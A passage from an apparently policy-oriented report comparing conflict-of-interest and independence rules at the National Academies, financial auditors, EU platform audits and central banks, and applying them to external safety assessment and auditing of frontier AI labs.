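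But the definition of a conflict has narrowed. In 2003, the president of a professional society that had taken a fixed position could have a conflict through duty to the society, even with no money involved. On the 2025 form, such a tie is a conflict only if the society also has a financial stake in the outcome. Otherwise it is just disclosed. Republican leaders of the House science committee objected to this change in April 2026. Some members of an Academies committee on extreme weather had ties to nonprofits that support climate lawsuits, and the leaders' *SST Leaders Request Information from NASEM* (2026) complained that non-financial conflicts "need only be disclosed, with no protocol for mitigation." The complaint has some force for somebody who helps run such a nonprofit, and so owes it loyalty as well as agreeing with it, but much less for a scientist who has merely written that climate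 change makes heatwaves worse.

### Members' own research and fixed positions

The 2003 policy addresses publishing more directly than any FDA rule. The National Academies expected members' own papers to be part of the evidence before a committee and did not ordinarily treat this as a conflict of interest. They treated a fixed position taken in articles, interviews or testimony as a potential source of bias, which they would consider when choosing the other members. They would exclude someone for bias alone only in an extreme case, such as when the person was wholly committed to one view and unwilling, or reasonably perceived to be unwilling, to consider contrary evidence.

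The Academies treated self-review as a conflict only if the "central purpose" of the study was to critically evaluate the member's own work or that of their immediate employer. Someone with this conflict could still supply information to the committee. Curt Furberg's analysis of Bextra was one piece of evidence in a review of three painkillers, so the rule would probably have let him vote on all three. The 2025 form has no separate question about self-review, but its questions about publications would reveal many cases.

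Under the National Academies' standards, Paul Christiano's forecasts would count as a possible bias, which the OpenAI Foundation would balance with other appointments. Zico Kolter's job at Gray Swan would be a financial conflict of interest in any decision that could directly and predictably affect the company.

Study committees disband when they finish, but the Academies also have standing boards that oversee their work, and these boards more closely resemble a lab's safety committee. Under the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), a board member with a financial conflict stays out of the related decision. A member who has published on the issue tells the rest of the board when it comes up, then participates fully. The policy gives the example of a member who has argued in a recent opinion piece that improving vehicles' fuel efficiency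 is the wrong environmental priority. If the board considers a study on fuel efficiency, the other members should know about the article so they can weigh that member's views accordingly.

### A climate committee from start to finish

In August 2025 the Academies announced a fast review of whether greenhouse gases endanger Americans' health and welfare. The Environmental Protection Agency had just proposed to rescind its 2009 finding that they do, on which many of its climate rules depended. The review was not typical, since it took just under six weeks, but more of its paperwork is public than usual. The House Oversight Committee obtained nearly 1,500 pages, and its Republican chair, Comer (2026), quoted from them in a letter accusing the Academies of bias. Comer was arguing a case against the Academies, but the documents are informative.

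Academies staff normally collect suggestions from many sources and propose a slate. Several levels of the organisation review it before the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list, according to an older description in EPA (2016). For the climate study, staff promised in an internal memo to leave out people who had "publicly taken strong positions" that might look politically driven. This promise went beyond the Academies' own policy and would have been hard to keep, because so many leading researchers in the field have spoken publicly about the evidence. Comer says many members had made statements in line with the eventual findings. He also says some had disclosed current ties to organisations with a financial stake, and that the Academies did not make these ties public.

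The National Academies disclosed two conflicts of interest in an appendix to *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025). Arthur Lee held shares in Chevron, which had also reimbursed his travel when he mentored its employees. John Wall held shares in Chevron, Shell and the engine maker Cummins. The Academies wanted one person with recent experience of the oil and gas industry and another who knew the car industry, and said they could find nobody equally qualified without a conflict.

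It is strange to call Wall's conflict "unavoidable", since he could have sold the shares. Ian Hogarth sold holdings that were much harder to sell when he took charge of Britain's AI taskforce. The Academies ask whether they could find another expert, but they could first ask whether this one could remove the conflict. Perhaps that is too much to expect of an unpaid volunteer on a six-week study. The two committee members' interests also make the result more believable, because the committee concluded that the evidence for the 2009 finding had grown stronger, which an oil company's shareholders would be unlikely to welcome.

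The public usually has 20 days to comment on a provisional list. The first closed meeting that Comer mentions took place on 20 August, 13 days after the announcement, so the committee seems to have started work before a normal comment period could have ended. Section 15 allows this if earlier comment is impracticable.

At its first meeting, a committee privately discusses its members' backgrounds, biases and possible conflicts of interest. People may admit more about themselves when no reporters are present, but outsiders can't check whether the committee treated similar people alike. The Academies have refused to give Comer minutes of the closed August meetings or the staff's internal assessments of conflicts.

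AIP, a federation of physics societies, reported that more than a dozen outside experts reviewed the draft. The National Academies ask reviewers whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. One reviewer was the climate scientist Inez Fung, whom the Academies had kept off the committee because her work raised "potential concerns of bias". This is a sensible way to use an expert with a known position, though Comer finds it contradictory, because Fung could point out errors without having a say in the conclusions. The Academies have not explained why her work disqualified her when other people's public statements did not disqualify them, and publishing a sentence or two on this might have settled the matter.

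Comer's main evidence that the Academies had decided the result in advance is weaker. He quotes a press release describing the harm from greenhouse gases as "beyond scientific dispute" and says it announced the start of the review, but his footnote cites the release that accompanied the finished report.

### Ties the Academies did not disclose

Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, examined the 20 experts behind a 2016 Academies report on genetically engineered crops. The report stated that the committee had found no conflicts of interest among its members. Krimsky and Schwab searched patent records, CVs, news articles and the disclosures in members' papers from 2012 to 2016, and found that six of the 20 had financial ties related to the subject. Five had patents or patent applications, five had received research funding from companies, and four of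 the six had both. All ten interests favoured genetic engineering.

Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against genetically engineered crops, so he had his own position. But anyone could check most of the evidence in public records. He and Krimsky used a broader definition of conflict than the Academies did, counting ties that had already ended, but only one of the six members was included because of that difference. The other five had patents or industry funding while they served.

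The study doesn't show how much any member stood to gain. A patent may earn its inventor nothing, and a broad report on crops might not directly affect any particular patent. The National Academies (2017) could have made that argument, but instead replied that every member had complied with their policy and called it "unfair and disingenuous" to apply a different one. They said the committee had reviewed about 1,000 publications and posted the funding sources of hundreds of them online. They did not address the claim that five members appeared to meet the Academies' own definition of a conflict.

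The safeguards before publication had not worked well either. At least one public comment had warned the Academies about the patents and funding of two of the six. The Academies keep comments about a committee's membership confidential, so outsiders could not see how they handled the warning. Krimsky and Schwab also doubted that colleagues would judge each other's fitness frankly at a first meeting, even in private. By then the names are public, and removing a member would embarrass everyone.

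After complaints about the crops report and an earlier one on pain treatment, the Academies agreed to review their policy, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Taylor reported in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that in May 2017 the Academies began printing members' conflicts in the reports themselves, instead of only online. This change would not have affected the crops report, because the Academies had not recognised any conflicts to print.

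The same problem returned in February 2021, with a report on drugs that companies sell in oversized vials, which leave patients and insurers paying for medicine that hospitals throw away. The committee advised Congress not to make companies refund the cost of the waste. Two of its 14 members had conflicts that the Academies had disclosed as unavoidable. POGO found that the report did not mention at least seven other members' current or past ties to drug companies. One of the seven, Anupam Jena, was earning $875 an hour as an expert witness for Merck, which also sells drugs in oversized vials, in a lawsuit about delayed competition.

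Under the 2003 guidelines for studies of regulation, work as an expert witness was a conflict if the lawsuit directly concerned the subject of the study, and this lawsuit didn't. Under the 2025 form, any current work as an expert witness for Merck is a conflict if the committee's work could directly and predictably affect Merck's finances, whatever the lawsuit is about. This is an improvement, because someone who depends on a company for income has a reason not to upset it on other subjects too.

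POGO still saw gaps in the policy. Holdings below $15,000 don't count as conflicts (the old limit was $10,000), and the limit applies to each asset, so a member could own $14,000 of shares in each of ten drug companies. Research funding doesn't count either if the funder awarded it on merit and put no restrictions on the work. Those terms protect the research, but a scientist who needs the grant renewed may still be reluctant to criticise the funder in a report.

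### Experiments on disclosure

The Academies now depend heavily on disclosure, but one experiment suggests that disclosing a conflict can make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to guess the value of jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance, while advisers could examine it closely and suggest a figure. Guessers were always paid more for accurate guesses. On average, advisers suggested about $16 when they were also paid more for accurate guesses, about $20 when they were paid more for high guesses and the guessers didn't know this, and about $24 when the guessers did know. The guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who didn't know.

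The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the guessers to discount their advice, or because they felt free to once the guessers had been warned. But the advisers were strangers to the guessers, had no professional reputation at stake, and had been assigned the conflict by the experimenters. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers turn down the incentive. Those who would have had to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and they gave less biased advice. In a 2019 study, Sah also found that disclosure could reduce bias where the professional norm was to put the client first.

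Experts invited onto an Academies committee also have a choice, since they can sell shares or give up consulting before the Academies publish anything, so the 2014 result is probably the better guide for them. It is also a reason to require disclosure before appointment, when experts can still get rid of the conflict, rather than in an appendix to the finished report.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that after an adviser disclosed a conflict, people could trust the advice less but feel pressed to follow it, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or people could decide in private. Readers of a printed report can decide in private, but committee members hear a colleague's disclosure in person and then have to argue with that colleague for months. These experiments all used money, so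 they can't show whether a list of someone's past articles makes colleagues more sceptical or the author more stubborn.

### Who decides what the sides are

Balance lets the Academies use experts with opinions, but someone has to decide which differences need balancing. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* criticised a provisional committee on the use of monkeys and other primates in research. Ten of its 13 members had used animals in their own work. Three of the committee's four questions concerned alternatives to animal testing, yet only three members had any expertise in those, and two of the three also used animals. The institute is an advocacy group, but its figures illustrate how a committee can include many kinds of biologist and still consist almost entirely of people whose careers depend partly on one answer.

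For the climate study, the Academies looked for balance mainly in people's backgrounds. According to E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate*, the 16 members included several who had worked in the fossil fuel industry. The House critics wanted a wider range of opinion about the science. But a committee with equal numbers of believers and doubters would badly misrepresent a field in which most researchers agree. If a committee only reflects the majority, however, its members may not notice an error they all share. Inviting a competent dissenter to review the draft would help catch such errors without misrepresenting the field.

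The person who approves a committee's balance can also have a position on the subject under review. A week before the review began, Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to a donor that the agency was relying on "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers," meaning a report that the Energy Department had commissioned from five researchers. Under the 2003 policy, the chair of the National Research Council made the final decision on appointments, and the academy's president holds that post. McNutt may have been right about the report, but critics could fairly ask for someone else to decide whether the committee was balanced. The critics have interests too. Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders Claim a Renowned Scientific Institution Has ‘Potential Conflicts’* noted that leaders of the House science committee had received generous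 donations from the fossil fuel industry.

Balance is harder to achieve when there are few experts to choose from. In December 2023, the Academies proposed two Harvard professors with a history of alcohol industry funding for a committee on drinking and health, then dropped both in response to a public outcry (Consumer Federation of America, 2024). The New York Times' *U.S. Diet Panel Adds Another Researcher With Alcohol Industry Ties* (2024) reported that the Academies then turned to a colleague of the two with a similar background. The Academies did not appoint the last two members until March. Either they had not searched widely enough, or most experts on this research had taken industry money.

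The 2003 policy included a procedure for small fields, but only for committees that judge applications for grants and fellowships. An expert with a tie to one applicant could serve if the Academies disclosed the tie, kept the expert out of that decision and maintained a public record of the exclusion. This procedure works because each application is a separate decision, whereas a report on crops is harder to divide. The six members with financial ties supplied all of that committee's expertise in plant breeding, weed science and several other subjects, so nobody else on it could have written those chapters with authority. Decisions to release AI models are also separate, but recusing either of the two machine learning researchers on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would still remove half of the committee's machine learning researchers from the decision.

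## Financial auditors: bans, rotation and who pays

The National Academies can keep an expert with a conflict of interest if they consider the conflict unavoidable and disclose it. American companies that sell shares to the public can't do this with their auditors, the outside accounting firms that check their annual accounts. An accountant who owns a single share in a company can't work on its audit, even if they disclose it.

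Auditing relies on bans because the company under audit pays the audit firm, and because the investors who read the result can't watch the audit or question the auditor. The company often pays the same firm for decades, so the firm always has a reason to keep it happy. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revised its rules in 2000, it noted in *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* that nearly half of American households had money in the stock market. Unlike an auditor, an FDA committee usually meets in public and advises an agency that has its own scientists and can reject the advice.

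### Four principles and a list of bans

The SEC's Rule 2-01 begins with a general standard. An accountant isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the accountant can't be objective and impartial. To apply this standard, the SEC looks first at four principles, which the Code of Federal Regulations lists in a note at the start of the rule:

| Principle | Example from accounting | Possible counterpart at an AI lab |
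|---|---|---|
| No shared or conflicting interest with the client | An auditor owns the client's shares | An assessor holds equity in the lab |
| No auditing one's own work | A firm designs the client's accounting system, then checks the figures | Apollo Research judges a training method it helped OpenAI to test |
| No acting as the client's management or employee | An audit partner sits on the client's board | Gray Swan assesses OpenAI's models while its chief scientist is a director of OpenAI's parent |
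| No advocacy for the client | A firm argues the client's case in court | An assessor lobbies for a bill on the lab's behalf |

The fourth principle covers only advocacy in the client's favour. FDA officials excluded Curt Furberg and Sanjay Kaul because they had criticised a product, but an accountant who had publicly criticised a company's accounts would not breach any of the four principles. The company doesn't need a rule to exclude such critics, because it chooses its own auditor and wouldn't hire them.

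Most of the rest of Rule 2-01 is a list of specific bans. In *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence*, a 2022 statement without legal force, the SEC's accounting staff complained that some firms treated this list as a checklist. They wrote that obeying the bans is necessary but not sufficient, because the general standard always applies, and that safeguards can't cure a breach. SEC staff therefore use judgement too, but mainly to catch problems that the bans missed, whereas FDA officials can use theirs to admit an adviser whom the ordinary rule would exclude.

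The SEC rarely brings a case on the general standard alone. Its staff counted four in a decade, all against Ernst & Young. Two of them, in 2016, were about personal relationships. One audit partner had become a close friend of a client's finance chief, and another was romantically involved with a client's chief accounting officer. The same standard could apply to some of the social ties that METR's staff have with lab employees.

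### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Several of Enron's accounting managers had come from Andersen. When Carl Bass, a specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and in early 2001 Andersen stopped him from advising on the account. Enron went bankrupt that December after admitting it had overstated its profits for years. Andersen, whose staff had destroyed documents about the audit, collapsed soon afterwards.

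Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act bars an audit firm from keeping a client's books, designing its financial systems, valuing its assets, doing its actuarial work or running its internal audit. The firm also can't act as the client's manager, investment bank or lawyer. It can give tax advice if the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves it first. The committee also hires the auditor, so the managers who prepare the accounts no longer choose who checks them.

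The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both leave the audit after five years, and SEC rules keep them off it for another five. Rotation brings in someone new to question old decisions, but the new partner still works for a firm that wants to keep the client and can stay for as long as the client wants.

The Act's cooling-off period lasts a year. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive, finance chief or head of accounting within that time, their accounting firm can't do the company's next audit. The person can still take the job, but the firm loses the audit, so it has a reason to discourage such moves. Under the same rule in AI, a lab that disliked METR's reports could disqualify METR for a year by hiring its lead assessor into a senior job. A large company can turn to another accounting firm, but few organisations besides METR can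 assess a frontier lab.

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audits and can punish firms. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, so the accounting firms can't threaten its budget. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, still weakened the inspections by hiring former PCAOB employees, who obtained lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for those audits. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating on internal exams. The one-year cooling-off rule didn't apply to these hires, because it covers moves from the auditor to the client, not from the inspector to the auditor.

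### What an auditor may publish

A financial auditor normally publishes only one document about a client each year, the audit report. Most reports contain a standard opinion that the accounts fairly present the client's finances. If the auditor disagrees, it can qualify the opinion, give an adverse one or decline to give any.

Since 2019, auditors' reports on the largest American companies have also had to describe critical audit matters. These are issues the auditor raised with the audit committee that concern a material part of the accounts and required especially difficult judgement. One example is the value of a newly bought business whose future profits are uncertain. The auditor explains why the matter was difficult and how the audit dealt with it. But the PCAOB doesn't expect an auditor to reveal anything the company hasn't made public, unless the explanation would make no sense without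 it.

Professional rules forbid auditors from disclosing a client's confidential information without consent, except in cases such as court orders and inspections. Accounting firms publish plenty of research on tax, regulation and the economy, but an audit partner who sees signs of a crash in a client's files can't use them in an article about the industry.

AI assessors have much more freedom than financial auditors to speak publicly about the companies they assess. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, and Apollo Research has publicly complained about OpenAI. People at both organisations also publish research on frontier models. An accountant who discussed a client this openly could face professional discipline.

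Confidentiality encourages clients to show their auditors everything. Investors can still learn a lot from a one-page audit opinion because accountants work to detailed common standards. AI safety lacks the standards that Ajeya Cotra said auditing needs, so readers of a one-page opinion that a model is acceptably safe would mostly learn the assessor's own view.

AI labs could, however, copy the disclosure rules that apply when an auditor leaves. If a public company dismisses its auditor, or the auditor resigns, the company must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over accounting. The auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. If OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a similar duty, an assessor who had lost access after a critical report would have a formal opportunity to say so publicly.

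### Whether consulting makes auditors lenient

Congress barred most consulting for audit clients because it believed that the fees made auditors lenient. The evidence for this is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors relatively more for other services made larger discretionary adjustments to their earnings and were more likely to report profits at or just above analysts' forecasts. Both can be signs that managers have manipulated the figures. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) controlled for differences in company performance, and most of the association disappeared.

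Other researchers used different signs of leniency. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who earned large consulting fees from companies in financial trouble were no less willing to warn that the client might not survive. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. Corrections were not more common where the auditor had designed the financial systems or done the internal audit, two services that Congress had just banned. They were less common where the auditor had given tax advice, perhaps because it had learned more about the company. They were more common where the auditor had earned fees for miscellaneous other services.

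These results don't show that the bans were a mistake. Companies chose how much consulting to buy, and those that bought a lot may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The studies also couldn't test a more basic conflict, because the client paid every auditor in them, whether or not it also bought consulting. Testing that conflict required auditors whom the client neither chose nor paid.

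### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such a test in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which funds and publishes evaluations of development programmes. The researchers moved 233 randomly chosen plants to a new system for two years, while the others continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

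Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool. The fee was high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent technical agency revisited a random sample of plants to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accuracy.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as dust and soot, when 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants that didn't pay them, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Plants in the new system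 also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so we can't tell from their results how much each change contributed. A regulator that only paid auditors from a central pool might achieve much less. Someone also has to act on an honest report. The plants had a reason to clean up because the regulator could penalise them, but no regulator has comparable standards for how often an AI agent may deceive its developers.

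Even so, the experiment exposes a weakness in how AI labs now arrange assessments. An assessor needs the lab to invite it back, even if, like Transluce, it is unpaid. If an outside body drew each year's assessor at random from six qualified organisations, a lenient assessor would have only a one-in-six chance of getting the same lab the next year, so it would gain very little from being lenient. Random assignment would also send assessors from one lab to its rivals, so labs would need confidence that assessors wouldn't pass on their secrets.

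Spot-checks are harder to apply to AI oversight. A second team can remeasure emissions from the same chimney, and it could rerun an AI evaluation to see whether it gets a similar score. But it can't check a judgement this way, such as METR's that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low. The best available check on a judgement may be to give a second assessor the same evidence and publish both conclusions.

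European audits of large online platforms suggest that auditors don't always give favourable reports to the clients who pay them. The campaign group Counter Extremism Project (2021) had proposed an industry-wide fund to pay the auditors, but Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, makes each platform pay for its own yearly independent audit. When auditors examined 19 services in 2024, all but one of their reports included negative conclusions, according to Compact, a Dutch magazine on IT auditing. A platform can fail on a minor obligation and pass on the important ones, so this doesn't prove the audits were rigorous. But the auditors, who knew that the European Commission was also watching the platforms, evidently felt able to criticise their clients.

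### AVERI's proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed applying many of the accounting rules to AI. Miles Brundage, the EU panel member who once led policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he described it as a nonprofit think tank that aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal.

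The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, an auditor relies heavily on information from the lab. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the lab. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and think the third and fourth aren't feasible yet. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of AI, and would draw adverse conclusions if a lab refused access without a good reason.

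A lead auditor could not own shares in the lab. Audit firms would keep audits separate from consulting, and staff moving between labs and auditors, in either direction, would observe cooling-off periods. All contracts would use standard terms, making it harder for labs to shop around for a lenient auditor. An oversight body modelled on the PCAOB would check the auditors' work.

Firms would also have to avoid earning too much of their income from any one client. Accountancy rules often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor with seven clients paying equal fees would earn about 14% from each, and it would need more than ten to get below 10%. There may not be that many frontier labs willing to hire it, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit. A firm could also take on clients other than frontier labs, but then it would spend less of its time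 on the labs.

They were more cautious about who should pay. They discussed insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy, but recommended none because there was too little evidence. They did want progress in moving away from direct payment by the end of 2026, before the sector grew much larger.

The proposal's many co-authors include people at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates for the work. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Many of those donors probably hold equity in their employers, though they may also sincerely want them to face more scrutiny. Several of the proposal's rules would be inconvenient for the assessors who helped to write it, which counts in its favour.

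### The first legal duties

Illinois enacted the first American law requiring outside audits of AI developers on 6 July 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, including the promises in the framework the developer wrote. The auditor does not have to assess the quality of the framework as part of this audit.

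The independence clause is short. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, and the lead auditor must sign it. Compared with the older rules, and with what AVERI wants, this leaves a good deal out:

| Rules | Who pays | Other work for the client | Rotation |
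|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley and SEC rules | The company | Ban on most consulting | Lead partner after five years |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform | Ban on related services for a year before and after | Firm after ten years |
| Illinois Act | The developer | No specific ban | None |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Undecided | Strict separation from audits | No fixed period |

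On a plain reading, a consultancy could help a lab write its safety framework in the spring and audit the lab's compliance in the autumn, as long as its fees didn't count as a financial interest. An individual auditor who owned Anthropic shares might only have to disclose them, because the ban applies to the firm. The Act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and a court might decide that these include accountancy's independence rules. Legislators could settle the question before 2028, but technology lobbyists were already planning to seek changes of their own, according to Miller (2026), *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation*.

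Under the Illinois Act, the developer publishes the report, not the auditor. The developer can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must explain the redactions as far as it can. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, noted that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The Act also lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor and gives the auditor no right to comment on redactions. A lab could obey the Act and still tell the public less than Anthropic's voluntary terms with METR would allow.

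The EU has a weaker duty. Developers that sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI under the AI Act, agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models for systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already found safe. The evaluators need expertise and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. These requirements don't mention financial ties, although the AI Office has separately proposed scoring evaluators' independence.

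Elsewhere, audits remain optional or hypothetical. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins, another law firm, points out that this doesn't require them to have an audit. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organisations (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). A New York State Senate bill would accredit verifiers partly on how well they can handle conflicts of interest. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require audits nationally and override state laws on the subject, but MLex (2026) reported in September that it had not advanced.

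California may go further. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the state's law into practice, that California will need more and better outside assessment. The author notes show how quickly people in this field move between policy work, AI companies and government. They list Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of Anthropic's trustees, as "now at Anthropic" after doing the work at Carnegie. Dean Ball, an adviser on the report and a co-author of AVERI's paper, had moved to OpenAI. Another contributor had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' safety incident reports. The notes disclose these moves, and nobody has suggested that they affected the text. But an accountancy-style cooling-off period covering policy work would have applied to some of them.

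### The shortage of assessors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. More than 100 of them were technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20. If accountancy's bans on shares, recent jobs and close personal ties all applied to these people, hardly anyone might be left to do the assessments.

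Auditing AI labs may take more people than the labs expect. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs somebody to match every role on the development team. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes him and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo wants auditors to spend their time with a lab's people, but both he and Edwards worry about the effects of that contact.

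Even accountancy, with its far larger workforce, can run short of independent auditors. Only four firms audit most of the biggest companies. If one of them audits a company and two others do consulting work that its auditor is barred from doing, the company has only one of the four left to switch to. A lab that hires METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce for different research projects could also run out of independent auditors without intending to. It could avoid this by deciding early which organisation will do its audit and giving its other projects to the rest.

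Some bans would do the field little harm. An assessor doesn't need to own shares in the lab it assesses, and the Digital Services Act's one-year ban on related services would still let an organisation sell other work to a different lab. A long cooling-off period would do much more harm, because it would exclude recent employees who know where a lab's problems are likely to be. Brundage and colleagues would let these people work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question, under a lead auditor without such ties. The EU's audit rules for platforms, published on EUR-Lex, are stricter. They allow subcontractors but require them to meet the same independence conditions as the main auditor. For AI, the looser approach seems better for now, provided the auditor's report lists the subcontractors and what they worked on.

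The consequences of a shortage also depend on what the law requires when a lab can't find an auditor. The Illinois audit duty has no exception for this, so developers there have a reason to help new auditors get started before 2028. Under the EU code, a developer may go ahead without a qualified evaluator if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still couldn't find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Stricter independence rules could therefore leave some models with no outside evaluation. The AI Office could reduce that danger by keeping a list of available evaluators and requiring a developer to approach everyone on it before using the exception.

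## Central bankers: rules for speaking in public

Central bankers, who set interest rates, talk publicly about their work all the time, while financial auditors say almost nothing in public about the companies they audit. Members of a rate-setting committee give speeches and interviews, some publish research, and those who are outvoted can explain their votes under their own names. They do this while helping to make decisions that can move the prices of bonds, shares and currencies within seconds. Paul Christiano's position at OpenAI is closer to a central banker's than to an auditor's, because central bankers keep publishing their views between votes.

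### What Federal Reserve officials may say

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, sets interest rates through its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). The governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks take part in its meetings, up to 19 people in all. Only 12 of them vote at a time, but the *FOMC Policy on External Communications of Committee Participants* (2026) covers them all. The committee adopted the policy in 2011 and reaffirmed it in January 2026. Participants are "free to explain their individual views", and the committee says open discussion of those views makes it more accountable.

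Several of the limits protect other committee members. An official may say that rates ought to rise, but may not predict that the committee will raise them, describe a colleague's opinion, or characterise a meeting beyond what is in the minutes. Members can therefore raise an idea in private without a colleague repeating it in a speech. Christiano kept to a similar limit when he said he was speaking as a private citizen and did not reveal the views of anyone at OpenAI.

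Fed officials often begin a speech by saying that the views are their own. The policy for participants doesn't require this, but a separate policy requires staff to make clear that their comments are "solely their own responsibility". Staff also may not give opinions on coming rate decisions, though they can publish research on how past decisions turned out. A possible reason for the stricter rules on staff, who have no vote, is that traders might take a staff economist's forecast as a leak of what the committee has been reading. A governor's opinion is news because the governor votes, and a disclaimer can't change that.

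Under the rules on equal access, participants should, as far as possible, avoid sharing their views on policy with anyone who could profit from them, unless they have already stated those views publicly. They may meet bankers privately to hear about the economy, preferably with a Fed staff member present, but they may not discuss monetary policy at a private meeting with a company's selected clients. By this standard, Christiano was right to give his forecasts on a podcast, but it would have been wrong to give them to a few investors the week before, even if he had revealed nothing confidential.

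The Fed calls its quiet period a blackout. Meeting participants don't discuss the economy or monetary policy with the public during a blackout, apart from the chair's press conference. It begins on the second Saturday before a meeting and ends at midnight on the day after the meeting, so it lasts 13 days for an ordinary two-day meeting. The Atlanta Fed's *Blackout Periods* page lists one from 28 November to 10 December 2026. With eight meetings a year, the blackouts total 104 days, or more than a quarter of the year.

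### The Bank of England's outside members

Britain's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members. Five are full-time Bank of England officials, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, appoints the other four from outside. City AM's *Bank of England* reports that these external members work part time and can serve up to two three-year terms. It also reports the appointment of one of them, Alan Taylor, a professor at Columbia University. Swati Dhingra, another external member, teaches at the London School of Economics. She became director of the journal *Review of Economic Studies* in 2023, a few months after joining the committee, according to the Bank of England's *Dr. Swati Dhingra reappointed to the Monetary Policy Committee*.

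The Bank of England's *MPC external communications code* resembles the Fed's policy in most respects but adds a rule on research:

| Subject | Fed participants | Fed staff with confidential information | Bank of England members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own opinion on future rates | Allowed outside the blackout | Not allowed | Allowed with care outside the quiet period |
| Written duty to add a disclaimer | No | Yes | No |
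| Drafts to colleagues before publication | No rule in the policy | No rule in the policy | Two working days ahead |
| Quiet period | Second Saturday before a meeting to the day after | Same dates | Usually 8 or 9 days, ending when the decision is published |

Members must treat an academic paper like a speech. If it bears on the committee's decisions, they must send it to the other members and the press office at least two working days before publication. The other members can comment on the paper but can't veto it. Helen Toner could easily have followed this procedure with her paper, since academic papers take months to produce.

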